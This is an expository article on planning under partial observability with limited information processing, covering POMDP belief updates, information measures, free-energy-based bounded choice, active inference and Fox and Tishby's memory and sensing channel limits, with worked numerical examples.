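# Control with limited information processing: approximate beliefs and the free-energy principle

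## Hidden states, exact beliefs and measures of information

An agent usually sees only part of its situation. A robot in an office building gets noisy readings of walls and corners, and a gambler sees past races but not the condition of the horses on the day. In principle, the agent's best strategy is to keep a probability distribution over the possible current states of its situation, update it with each observation, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. Control with limited information processing is the study of agents whose sensors and memory carry too little information per time step to do this, and of the simpler summaries they should keep instead.

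*Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (Fox and Tishby, 2012) proposes choosing the summary that minimises expected cost plus a penalty on information. This sum is called free energy because it has the same form as a quantity in physics. The proposal relaxes an exact method that is several decades older.

### The decision problem

The exact method belongs to a model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the general framework, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Time runs in steps, and the model has six parts:

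- a set of world states w, exactly one of which holds at each step
- a set of observations o that the agent may receive
- a set of actions a
- transition probabilities p(w′ | w, a), the chance that the world moves to state w′ when it was in w and the agent did a
- observation probabilities σ(o | w), the chance of observing o when the state is w
- a cost c(w, a) for doing a in state w

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims for a low expected cost, either summed over some number of steps or averaged over a long run. (Many authors maximise rewards instead, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.) In a passive POMDP, the case that Fox and Tishby study, actions incur costs but do not affect the state. For example, a bet on a horse race can lose money but does not affect the race.

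If an agent chooses actions from its latest observation alone, it acts the same way whenever observations match, as the office robot would in corridors that look alike. The agent could instead use a full record of its observations and actions. But that record grows without end, and the number of possible records to which a policy must assign an action grows exponentially with the record's length.

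### The exact belief and why it is enough

The exact belief sits between these two. It is the probability distribution b(w) over the current state given everything observed and done so far, starting from some initial distribution. The agent revises it in two moves. First it predicts, by pushing the old belief through the transition probabilities:

predicted(w′) = Σ p(w′ | w, a) b(w), summed over the old states w

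Then it observes o and reweights each state by how likely that state was to produce o:

b′(w′) = σ(o | w′) × predicted(w′) / Pr(o)

Here Pr(o) is the sum of the numerator over all w′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule applied repeatedly.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. Suppose the agent starts out equally unsure among the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its beliefs for the four squares, from west to east, are then 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about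 where it is, even though each observation on its own only rules out the goal square.

The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, so an agent that has the belief gains nothing from also keeping the history. By the Markov property, once the current state is fixed, the past has no further bearing on future states, observations or costs. The history is therefore useful only as evidence about the current state, and the belief already contains all of that evidence. A plan's expected cost for the agent is the average of its expected costs from each state, weighted by b(w), so two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same expected cost. Updating the belief requires only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the history as it goes.

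Other summaries can also be sufficient. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), a summary is sufficient if the agent can update it step by step and it yields the same distribution over the current state as the full history does. The single most probable state does not meet this condition. A robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor may do best to look for a sign on the wall, but if it stored only "fourth floor", it would have no reason to look.

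All this assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. If the model's transition or observation probabilities are wrong, the same calculation gives a wrong belief that is no longer a sufficient statistic.

### Two states and an unreliable sensor

A simple example is a world with two states, left and right. Both states are equally likely at the start, and at each step the state switches with probability 0.2. A sensor reads the state correctly with probability 0.8. The agent's actions do not affect the state.

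Suppose the first reading is "left". The belief in left becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Before the next reading, the agent has to allow for a switch, which lowers its prediction to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second "left" raises the belief to 0.544 / 0.608 = 0.895, whereas a "right" lowers it to 0.136 / 0.392 = 0.347.

If the state never changed, one reading of each kind would cancel out and return the belief to 0.5. Here the newer reading counts for more because the older one is partly out of date. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, make this discounting explicit for this kind of two-state problem. They write the belief as log odds, L = ln(b / (1 − b)), so that each reading adds or subtracts a fixed amount, here ln 4 = 1.386. Between readings, the chance of a switch pulls L towards zero. With a switching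 probability H, a weak belief keeps about a fraction 1 − 2H of its log odds, which is 0.6 in the example. For strong beliefs, the prediction levels off at ln((1 − H)/H), again ln 4, or a probability of 0.8, because even an agent certain of the present state must allow a 0.2 chance that it is about to change. An unbroken run of "left" readings can therefore raise the belief to at most about 0.925.

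### What exactness costs

The two-state belief is a single real number between 0 and 1, and the exact update uses all of its digits. In the example, every "left" reading leaves the belief above 0.56 and every "right" reading leaves it below 0.44, whatever came before. Anyone who has the belief to full precision can therefore identify the last reading, undo that update, and repeat this back to the first reading, so the belief encodes the whole history. After 20 steps it can take 2²⁰ different values, a little over a million.

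A passive process with |O| possible observations can lead to up to |O|ᵀ different beliefs after T steps. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, find that an observer who watches the output of a hidden chain with finitely many states can typically reach uncountably many beliefs. The number stays finite in special cases, for instance when the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state.

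Rounding the belief to a grid works for two states but soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The distributions over n states form a simplex, a generalised triangle of n − 1 dimensions whose edges have length √2. According to Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tiling it with cells of edge length ε takes (√2/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ cells. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14 cells for two states and about 23 billion for ten.

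How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, point out that robots could already update a belief over a million states in real time. They locate the difficulty in planning, which means working out the best action for every belief the agent might come to hold. At the time, exact planning looked infeasible beyond a few dozen states, which is why practical solvers approximate. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) reports that updating is itself computationally demanding for the small processors embedded in robots, even when the filter is approximate, and adds that an agent without a model of the world cannot compute a belief at all. The two assessments are compatible, because a well-equipped robot tracking its own position is a favourable case, and an animal or a cheap controller may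 face a harder one.

Most of the stored detail also has very little effect on later beliefs. In the example, if one agent's first reading is "left" and another's is "right", their beliefs start 0.6 apart. After both then receive "left" four times, their beliefs are 0.925 and 0.921. An exact reasoner carries that difference forward indefinitely.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The theory uses measures from Claude Shannon's information theory to quantify how much information an agent keeps, as opposed to how many digits it writes down. These measures are in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if they are natural.

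Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities P(x), it is H(X) = Σ P(x) log(1/P(x)). Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit. If the belief in one of the two states is 0.8, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits, and at 0.895 it is 0.485 bits.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another distribution Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). The belief (0.8, 0.2) departs from the even start (0.5, 0.5) by 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.322 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

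Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. The first sensor reading cuts the entropy of the state from 1 bit to 0.722, so the two share 0.278 bits. This equals the divergence just computed because mutual information is the average divergence of the updated belief from the belief before the update, and here both possible readings move the belief equally far. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same quantity as the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This form shows that I(X;Y) is symmetric and is zero only when X and Y are independent.

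By the data-processing inequality, if X influences Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing Y therefore cannot add information about X. The world affects any agent's memory only through the agent's observations, so the memory can never hold more information about the world than the observations did, and the agent cannot later reconstruct from memory alone what it failed to store.

The inequality also applies over time, because the first reading gives information about the next state only through the present one. It provides 0.278 bits about the present state but only 0.096 bits about the next. A new reading, taken in the next state, provides 0.278 bits about that state by itself, and the two readings together provide 0.340. Storing the first reading exactly therefore takes one bit of memory and adds 0.062 bits about the next state.

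### Limits outside the agent and limits inside it

Fox distinguishes two kinds of constraint that are easily confused. External limits are part of the world. σ determines what the sensor can show, and p determines what the agent's actions can do. Choosing actions at random only mixes the transitions available under p. A POMDP includes both of these limits by construction, and the exact belief is the best response to the limit on sensing.

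Internal limits are those of the agent itself, which may be unable to attend to everything its sensors pick up, remember everything it has attended to, or carry out an intended action precisely. Fox treats each limit as a communication channel inside the agent that can pass a limited amount of mutual information per step. He also lets such a limit represent scarce computation, but this is a looser use because a long, hard calculation may pass very little information.

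An agent with internal limits has a memory state m in place of the full history. It can know the world only through its approximate belief, which is the distribution over the current state given m. Many histories share one memory state, so the designer must decide which histories to group together. Fox and Tishby want a memory that is no longer sufficient but keeps the external cost low, and that holds no more information than this level of cost requires.

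The cost must be considered because probabilities alone do not determine what is useful. Suppose the agent in the two-state example must name the state at every step and incurs a cost of 1 for each mistake. A "left" reading always leaves the belief in left above one half, and a "right" reading always leaves it below, so an exact reasoner names whatever the sensor has just shown. An agent with no memory does the same, so both incur an average cost of 0.2 per step, and the history encoded in the exact belief does nothing to lower the cost in this task.

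Now suppose that wrongly naming left carries a loss of 3, while wrongly naming right still carries a loss of 1. Naming left is the better choice only when the belief in left exceeds 0.75. Two "left" readings give a belief of 0.895, but "right" followed by "left" gives 0.653, so the earlier reading changes the decision. An agent that uses only the latest reading has an average loss of 0.40 per step, and one that also remembers the reading before has an average loss of 0.324. Extending the memory to three readings changes no decisions, and extending it to four reduces the loss by less than 0.003. Which information is worth keeping therefore depends on the losses as well as the probabilities, and an agent with limited memory needs some way to weigh a reduction in loss against the bits required to achieve it.

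## The free-energy principle for choice when information has a price

The simplest case of this trade-off has no memory and no hidden state. An agent picks one action a from a finite set of actions with known costs c(a). If using information carried no penalty, the agent would always pick the lowest-cost action. Under the free-energy principle, the agent has a default policy π₀(a), the probabilities with which it acts when it ignores the costs, for example out of habit. The agent may adopt a different policy π(a), but it incurs a penalty for moving away from the default.

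### One choice and a fixed default

The payment is the KL divergence of π from π₀, in nats, multiplied by the price of information γ, which converts nats into units of cost. The agent minimises the free energy, which is the expected cost plus this payment:

F(π) = Σ π(a) c(a) + γ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

A short calculation finds the minimum. Define the policy

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(−c(a)/γ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(−c(a)/γ)

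where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives c(a) = γ ln π₀(a) − γ ln π\*(a) − γ ln Z. Put this into F, and the default cancels:

F(π) = γ D(π‖π\*) − γ ln Z

Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the single best policy, and its free energy is −γ ln Z. Any other policy is worse by γ times its divergence from π\*. Physicists call π\* a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with cost as the energy and γ as the temperature. Many papers use β = 1/γ instead of γ.

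Suppose the default chooses an action of cost 1 with probability 0.8 and an action of cost 0 with probability 0.2, and let β = 2, so that each nat of information adds 0.5 to the free energy. The weights are 0.8 × exp(−2) = 0.108 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which sum to Z = 0.308. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.351 and 0.649. The expected cost is 0.351, the divergence from the default is 0.474 nats, and the free energy is 0.351 + 0.5 × 0.474 = 0.588, which agrees with −0.5 ln 0.308. Staying with the default would give a free energy of 0.8, and always taking the zero-cost action would give 0.805, all of it from the information term.

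| β | γ | Probability of the cheaper action | Expected cost | Information (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very large | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.292 | 0.708 | 0.024 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.351 | 0.474 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 1.452 | 0.317 |
| very large | near 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |

When β is very small, the penalty for departing from the default keeps the agent close to it, and the agent's free energy is close to the default's average cost. When β is very large, the agent takes the lowest-cost action almost every time, and its free energy approaches that action's cost. If several actions tie for the lowest cost, the agent divides its choices among them in proportion to their default probabilities. An action with zero default probability is never chosen, whatever the value of β, because choosing it would make the divergence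 infinite. Every other action has positive probability at any finite β.

For each unit by which one action's cost is lower than another's, the rule adds β to the log odds in its favour. In the example, the default log odds of the lower-cost action are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, and adding 2 gives 0.614, or a probability of 0.649. The odds between two actions therefore don't depend on which other actions are available, as long as β and the default odds between the two stay fixed. Choice theorists have criticised this property strongly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reply that a new option may change both the default and the agent's β.

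The minimum, −γ ln Z, can also be read as a certainty equivalent, the sure cost that the agent would find no better or worse than making the choice and bearing the cost of information. In the example, the agent would accept a sure cost of up to 0.588 to avoid the decision. In a sequence of decisions, the agent can use the certainty equivalent of a later choice as a single cost when making an earlier one.

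A designer may know the agent's capacity but not the price of information. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, sets out the standard correspondence between fixing a price and fixing a capacity. Minimising expected cost under a ceiling on the divergence gives the same Gibbs policy, and γ is then the rate at which expected cost falls as the ceiling rises. In the example, a ceiling of 0.474 nats gives the policy for β = 2, and any ceiling above ln 5 = 1.609 nats has no effect. The table shows that the agent uses more information as β rises. Bhandari's formal statement has the direction reversed, which must be a slip.

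### Choices that respond to an input

An agent's costs usually vary from one decision to the next. Let s be an input that the agent receives with probability p(s), let c(s, a) be the cost of action a when the input is s, and let π(a | s) be the policy. If the default π₀ is fixed, each input is a separate problem of the same kind, with its own Gibbs policy, proportional to π₀(a) exp(−c(s, a)/γ), and its own normaliser Z(s).

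The problem changes if the agent or its designer can also choose the default. Write π̄(a) = Σ p(s) π(a | s) for the average policy, which is how often the agent takes each action overall. For any policy and any default, the average divergence splits into two parts:

Σ p(s) D(π(· | s)‖π₀) = I(S;A) + D(π̄‖π₀)

The mutual information I(S;A) measures how much the agent's action depends on its input, and the default does not affect it. The other part is a penalty for a default π₀ that differs from the agent's average policy π̄. It is zero when π₀ = π̄, so the best default is the average policy. Fox obtains the same result by optimising the default as well and finding that it must equal the average policy at the optimum.

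A fixed default penalises the agent for departing from habit, even if it does the same thing every time, whereas an optimised default penalises it only for responding to its input. In the earlier example there was no input, so an agent with an optimised default would make the free action its habit and take it every time without penalty. This assumes that the agent or its designer can set the default without penalty, and that whoever sets it knows how often each input occurs. With an optimised default, what the agent does on a rare input also depends on what it does on common ones, because its actions on common inputs determine the default.

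With the best default, the agent minimises expected cost plus γ I(S;A). This is the central problem of rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication that tolerates some error. A sender describes a signal to a receiver over a link of limited capacity, and a distortion function gives the loss from reconstructing one signal as another. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between signal and reconstruction that keeps the average distortion at or below D. For the agent, the input is the signal, the action is the reconstruction and the external cost is the distortion.

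R(D) is convex and falls as the tolerated distortion rises, so each further reduction in distortion of the same size takes more information than the one before. For a Gaussian signal with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, up to D = σ². Each halving of the error takes another half bit but removes only half as much error as the previous halving. An agent that faces a price γ per nat moves along this curve until another nat would lower its cost by only γ.

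In Shannon's theory, R(D) is the lowest rate at which a sender can code signals in long blocks. An agent that must act at every step cannot wait for a block, so Fox relies on the designer's freedom to build an internal channel that suits the agent's inputs one at a time.

### Finding the best default, and why some actions disappear

The best policy depends on the default, and the best default depends on the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm alternates between the two:

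1. Start with a default that gives every action some probability.
2. For each input, compute the Gibbs policy for the current default.
3. Replace the default with the average of these policies, and return to step 2.

Each step solves half of the problem exactly, so the free energy never rises. For a single decision with given costs, the problem is convex and, as Fox notes, the iteration converges to the global optimum.

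Combining steps 2 and 3 shows what happens to each action. In every round, the default probability of action a is multiplied by

g(a) = Σ p(s) exp(−c(s, a)/γ) / Z(s)

At the optimum, g(a) must equal 1 for every action that the agent still uses. If g(a) stays below 1, the action loses a share of its probability in each round until that probability shrinks to zero. A fixed default would have kept it above zero. Optimising the default removes actions that earn too little, because the remaining actions then take less information to select.

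For example, suppose the agent sees a state that is left or right with equal probability. It can name the state, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, or pass, with a loss of 0.3. Let β = 2 again. If the default probability of each action is fixed at one third, the agent names the state correctly with probability 0.594, names it wrongly with probability 0.080, and passes with probability 0.326. The free energy is 0.289.

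If the default can change, each round of the algorithm multiplies the odds of passing by 0.967. After 116 rounds the probability of passing is below one per cent, and in the limit the agent never passes. It then names the correct state with probability 0.881 and the wrong one with probability 0.119, using 0.328 nats of information, and its free energy is 0.283. An agent that always passed would use no information and have a free energy of 0.3.

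In this symmetrical case, the best agent switches abruptly from never passing to always passing, and ignoring its input, as the price rises above about 0.555 per nat. No price makes a mixture of naming and passing strictly better, because Z is a weighted average of what each contributes, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two values. In other problems, the agent starts or stops using actions one at a time as the price changes.

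A similar threshold determines what an agent attends to. Bhandari cites the classical reverse water-filling result for several independent Gaussian quantities under squared error, in which the best channel allocates no bits to any quantity whose variance is below a common level. That level falls as capacity grows. If the "action" is the choice of a new memory state, the same mechanism can leave some available memory states unused.

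### Arguments for charging by divergence

The derivation assumes a penalty on KL divergence but does not justify that choice. Ortega and Braun have argued for it from axioms about preference and from axioms about cost.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, begin with an agent's behaviour, described by the probabilities of the events it brings about. They look for a utility function over those events that meets three conditions:

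- utilities are real numbers
- the utility of two events together is the utility of one plus the utility of the other given the first, up to a constant
- more probable events have higher utility

Probabilities of successive events multiply while their utilities add, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition while preserving order. Utility must therefore be γ ln P plus a constant, for some positive γ. If an agent with initial behaviour π₀ acquires a new objective on top of the utilities implicit in that behaviour, its new policy maximises the new objective's expected utility minus γ times the divergence from π₀. If utility is negative cost, this is again the Gibbs policy.

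The argument depends heavily on the condition that more probable events have higher utility. Under this condition, whatever an agent tends to do counts as what it wants, including habits it had before it considered the new objective. Someone who thinks of a default as inertia, or as a rough guess about which actions tend to be good, has little reason to accept this.

Their 2012 paper avoids this assumption by starting from costs. Suppose an agent narrows the possibilities from a set B to a subset A. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost depends only on the conditional probability P(A | B), that narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing at once, and that reaching a less probable set costs more. The cost must then be −γ ln P(A | B), where γ is a conversion factor. They illustrate this with a single gas molecule in a box held at constant temperature. Pushing the molecule into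 a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −ln p. Fixing which way a train faces settles one bit, as does pushing the molecule into half the box, but it takes far more work. They account for this difference through γ.

The logarithm follows from assuming that the information measure is additive over the stages of a decision. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that many other measures also rise as an agent reduces its uncertainty, but only KL divergence has a total that does not depend on how a decision is divided into steps. They also describe limits of KL divergence. It depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so it ignores the process in between. When an agent is short of time, memory and energy, a single divergence cannot show how to weigh them against each other. It also cannot distinguish two actions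 that are equally improbable under the default when one takes much longer to work out.

The principle also risks a regress. Minimising free energy is often harder than finding the action with the lowest loss, and if solving that problem also used the agent's limited resources, another theory would have to specify how much effort to spend on it. Gottwald and Braun avoid the regress by treating free energy as a description of what an agent does, not of what it computes. An agent may follow a simple procedure that doesn't involve calculating free energy, and an observer may still find that its choices fit the formula.

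*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives such a procedure. The agent draws an action a at random from its default π₀ and accepts it with probability exp(−β(c(a) − c_min)), where c_min is the lowest possible cost. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted action follows the Gibbs distribution exactly, because the probability of drawing and accepting a is proportional to π₀(a) exp(−βc(a)).

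In the two-action example with β = 2, the agent always accepts the free action and accepts the other with probability 0.135. A draw succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 = 0.308, so the agent needs 3.2 draws on average. As β grows, this average rises toward 5, because the default proposes the free action one time in five. The number of available actions does not by itself affect the average. With β = 2, splitting each action into a hundred variants with the same cost and total default probability still gives 3.2 draws. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a choice among one million options. The number of options the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in β improved the chosen option by less.

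The procedure needs a way to draw actions from the default, the cost of each action drawn, and a value for c_min. If the agent's guess for c_min is too low, it still gets the right probabilities but needs more draws than necessary. If the guess is too high, the agent accepts every drawn action whose cost is below the guess, which makes the probabilities wrong.

The procedure also supports the logarithm less than it may appear to. An agent looking for a target that the default hits with probability p needs 1/p draws on average, and Ortega and colleagues define the cost as γ times the logarithm of that number. Narrowing to an eighth of the possibilities in one search takes 8 draws on average, but halving them three times takes only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The logarithm makes the two routes cost the same. If each draw had a fixed cost instead, the expected total would grow exponentially with the number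 of nats. Sampling shows that a simple agent can produce Gibbs choices, but the argument for the cost's exact form still depends on additivity.

Ortega and Braun (2012) also consider an agent that draws a fixed number of options and keeps the best. They prove that the resulting probabilities approach those of a Gibbs policy exponentially fast as the number of draws and β increase together, and conclude that β represents the number of draws. But both sets of probabilities concentrate on the best option in that limit, so they would have to agree there, and at moderate values they can differ widely. In the example, keeping the better of two draws gives the better action a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.649 under the Gibbs policy with β = 2.

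### Other quantities called free energy

Statisticians use a quantity of the same form for a different purpose. Suppose an observer has seen data x and wants the distribution of a hidden variable z. Bayes' rule requires dividing by p(x), which may be too hard to compute. The observer can instead pick a distribution q(z) that minimises the variational free energy

Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/p(x, z)) = D(q‖p(z | x)) − ln p(x)

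Computing the left side does not require p(x), and minimizing it over all distributions gives the exact Bayesian posterior. In practice the observer searches only a restricted family, such as Gaussians, and uses the best member.

It is easy to convert one quantity into the other. If the default is the prior p(z), the cost is −ln p(x | z) and γ is 1, then the Gibbs policy is Bayes' rule and Z is p(x). But Gottwald and Braun argue that the two quantities differ in kind. Variational inference has no scarce resource to price. Its goal is the exact posterior, and any remaining divergence from it is an error caused by the restricted family. When information has a price, the best solution itself departs from the lowest-cost action, and γ has its own meaning because it reflects how tight the limit on information is.

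KL control uses the same charge for yet another purpose. Emanuel Todorov, in work from 2006 and 2009, and Bert Kappen, for continuous problems, studied an agent that sets the transition probabilities of the world directly and pays for their divergence from the passive dynamics, meaning how the world would move if left alone. Let v(w) be the lowest expected total of costs and charges from state w onwards, and let z(w) = exp(−v(w)/γ). Then

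z(w) = exp(−c(w)/γ) Σ p₀(w′ | w) z(w′), summed over the next states w′

where p₀ stands for the passive dynamics. This equation is linear in z, so standard linear algebra solves it, whereas ordinary planning has to take a minimum over actions at every state.

Ortega and Braun obtain KL control as the special case in which everything that happens is the agent's own action, chosen at a single β. To recover ordinary control in an uncertain world, they let β go to infinity for the agent's moves and to zero for nature's, which then follow their given probabilities. The default in KL control comes from the physics of the uncontrolled system, whereas in bounded choice it belongs to the agent. An agent in a POMDP is even further from KL control, since it does not see the state and can only mix the transitions its actions make available.

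Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and colleagues developed in neuroscience, extends variational free energy from perception to action. It describes preferences as a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are probable. Many versions rank actions by their expected free energy:

G(a) = −E[ln P(o)] − (expected information gain about the hidden state)

Here P(o) is the preferred distribution, and the agent favours actions with low G. Information enters this formula with the opposite sign from a price on information: G rewards actions for what their observations would teach the agent about the world, while the price penalises the dependence of the agent's actions on its inputs. Both terms can apply to the same agent, which might value learning but have little capacity to use what it learns.

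Gottwald and Braun doubt that expected free energy follows from variational inference. In ordinary variational inference, the observer fits q to a fixed reference, p(x, z). In the most common form of active inference, the reference contains the expected free energy, which itself depends on q, so the reference changes as the agent fits q to it. Practitioners mostly ignore this dependence and let perception and action minimise different functions. In Gottwald and Braun's grid-world simulations, agents behaved very differently when the dependence was included than when it was ignored. A later form of active inference avoids the problem by multiplying the preferred distribution directly into the model. Gottwald and Braun show that this form is a case of an older method called control as inference, in which the agent infers which actions are probable given that it will succeed.

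Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. Some evidence for this claim comes from a maze in which an agent can either guess which arm holds a reward or first visit a cue. Kuhn argues that an expected-utility agent that plans ahead goes to the cue, although proponents of the claim had described it as indifferent. He considers two steps in which a wrong arm has a payoff of −1 and the agent cannot leave it. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, and visiting the cue is worth 1.

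Kuhn then connects the theories for a single step. An expected-utility agent is penalised for the divergence of its predicted outcomes from a prior, which yields a Gibbs distribution over outcomes. Kuhn takes that distribution as the agent's preferences and substitutes it back. If the state is fully visible, the agent then minimises the divergence between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers, which is the expected free energy in that case. If the state is hidden, the two objectives differ by an entropy term, which gives the bounded agent an extra reason to keep its future observations varied.

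The result depends on two simplifications. Kuhn treats the preferred distribution as the same for every action, although the derivation produces a different one for each. Kuhn also drops ln Z as a constant, but Z generally varies between actions, and γ ln Z is the value a bounded agent assigns to an action, so dropping it can change the ranking. Kuhn therefore shows only that the theories coincide when the preferred distribution and Z are the same for every action.

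Even then, the preferences have to match. In Kuhn's example, a paraglider can try for a 1-kilometre mountain with a 0.6 chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 0.4 chance. Failure means landing in a chasm at height 0. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and equally uncertain outcomes, so an active-inference agent whose log preferences are proportional to height is indifferent between them. An expected-utility agent that dislikes risk picks the lower mountain. The two agents agree only if utility is a linear function of the reward, or if the active-inference agent has its own utility function.

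Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, connect expected free energy to planning with hidden states. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP that adds a bonus for properties of the agent's belief, such as certainty. Designers usually tune the weight of this bonus by hand. Cooper and Velasquez consider problems in which the agent observes a fixed hidden state some number of times, incurring a penalty each time, and then commits to a final action. They prove that, over a finite horizon without discounting, minimising expected free energy step by step gives the same policy as a ρ-POMDP whose bonus is the expected information gain in nats, with a weight of exactly 1. They prove this by reversing the sign of one recursion to obtain the other. They extend the result to problems in which the agent also moves around, provided that gathering information leaves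 the hidden part of the state unchanged.

It is less clear whether this removes the need for tuning. Cooper and Velasquez enter rewards directly instead of writing them as log-probabilities of preferred outcomes. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the decision problem the same but make the bonus a tenth as large relative to the rewards, so choosing the reward units also sets the bonus's weight.

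They also analyse a case with two equally likely states and at most one observation, which is correct with probability p and costs c. If a correct final action earns R⁺ and a wrong one R⁻, observing changes the expected reward by (p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻) − c. When this is positive, the agent should observe even without a bonus. When it is slightly negative, a weight of 1 can make the agent buy an observation that costs more than it adds in expected reward. Cooper and Velasquez report such over-exploration in a test problem where the reward for being right equals the penalty for being wrong.

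In larger problems, the agent with the bonus did much better than an agent that planned for reward alone when both looked the same number of steps ahead. On an 8 × 8 grid task, it succeeded in 66.5% of trials, against 2.5% for the reward-only agent. A planner with a short horizon can miss the later value of an observation, and the bonus partly makes up for that. With a long enough horizon and exact planning, no bonus could raise the expected reward, because the solution of the ordinary POMDP already includes the value of each observation for later decisions.

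## One memory update with limited sensing and limited memory

In the choices described so far, the agent responded to an input with known costs. An agent that tracks a hidden state has two inputs at every step, its old memory state and a new observation, and neither shows the hidden state directly. Fox and Tishby treat choosing the next memory state as the same kind of decision, and they penalize the information the agent takes from each input.

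### The passive problem

Actions don't affect the state in a passive POMDP, so the transition probabilities are p(w′ | w). At each step, the agent starts with a memory state m, receives an observation o, and draws a new memory state m′ from its inference policy q(m′ | m, o). The designer fixes the finite set of memory states in advance and looks for the best q.

Fox and Tishby use the memory state as the action too, so the external cost is a function c(w, m′) of the world state and the new memory state. In a betting problem, each memory state would be a bet. In the two-state example, the memory states are "left" and "right", and the agent names whichever one it is in.

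An agent with the exact belief could minimise its expected cost at each step without looking ahead. A limited agent has to look ahead because what it stores now determines what it can know later. The exception is the last step, when no later decision depends on the memory, and Fox and Tishby solve that step first.

For a single step, the designer needs the joint belief θ(m, w), the distribution of the old memory state m and the current world state w before the observation o arrives. Multiplying it by the observation probabilities σ(o | w) gives the joint distribution of m, w and o, the variables that matter to the update.

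### Two channels and three limits

The agent has a memory channel from its old memory state to the new one, with capacity R_M, and a sensing channel from the observation to the new memory state, with capacity R_S. Write M, O and M′ for the old memory, the observation and the new memory as random quantities. Fox and Tishby impose three limits:

- total: I(M, O; M′) ≤ R_M + R_S
- memory: I(M; M′ | O) ≤ R_M
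- sensing: I(O; M′ | M) ≤ R_S

The bar in I(M; M′ | O) means that the observation is already known, so this quantity measures what the old memory contributes to the new one beyond the observation. That contribution can only come through the memory channel. Likewise, whatever the observation contributes beyond the old memory must come through the sensing channel.

The two channels have three limits because their inputs overlap. The old memory usually contains some information about the next observation, and the agent can either remember this shared information or forget it and observe it again. The shared information counts towards the total limit, but not towards the memory limit or the sensing limit.

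In the two-state example, suppose the old memory is an exact copy of the previous sensor reading, and the new memory has to hold both that reading and the new one. The two readings agree with probability 0.608, so they share 0.034 bits, and the new memory holds 1.966 bits. At least 0.966 bits must come through each channel, and the remaining 0.034 can come through either.

These three limits also appear in a communication theorem by David Slepian and Jack Wolf, with entropies in place of mutual information. The theorem gives the rates at which two separate senders can describe two correlated signals without error. If the new memory must reproduce both inputs exactly, Fox and Tishby's limits reduce to Slepian and Wolf's. The version that tolerates errors is much harder. Wagner and Anantharam (2005), in *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem*, call it a long-standing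 unsolved problem and prove only a tighter bound on the rates. Fox and Tishby avoid the difficulty by letting q depend on both inputs jointly, on the grounds that memory interacts with perception in animals. They count a pair of capacities as achievable if some q satisfies all three limits, and do not construct codes for the two channels.

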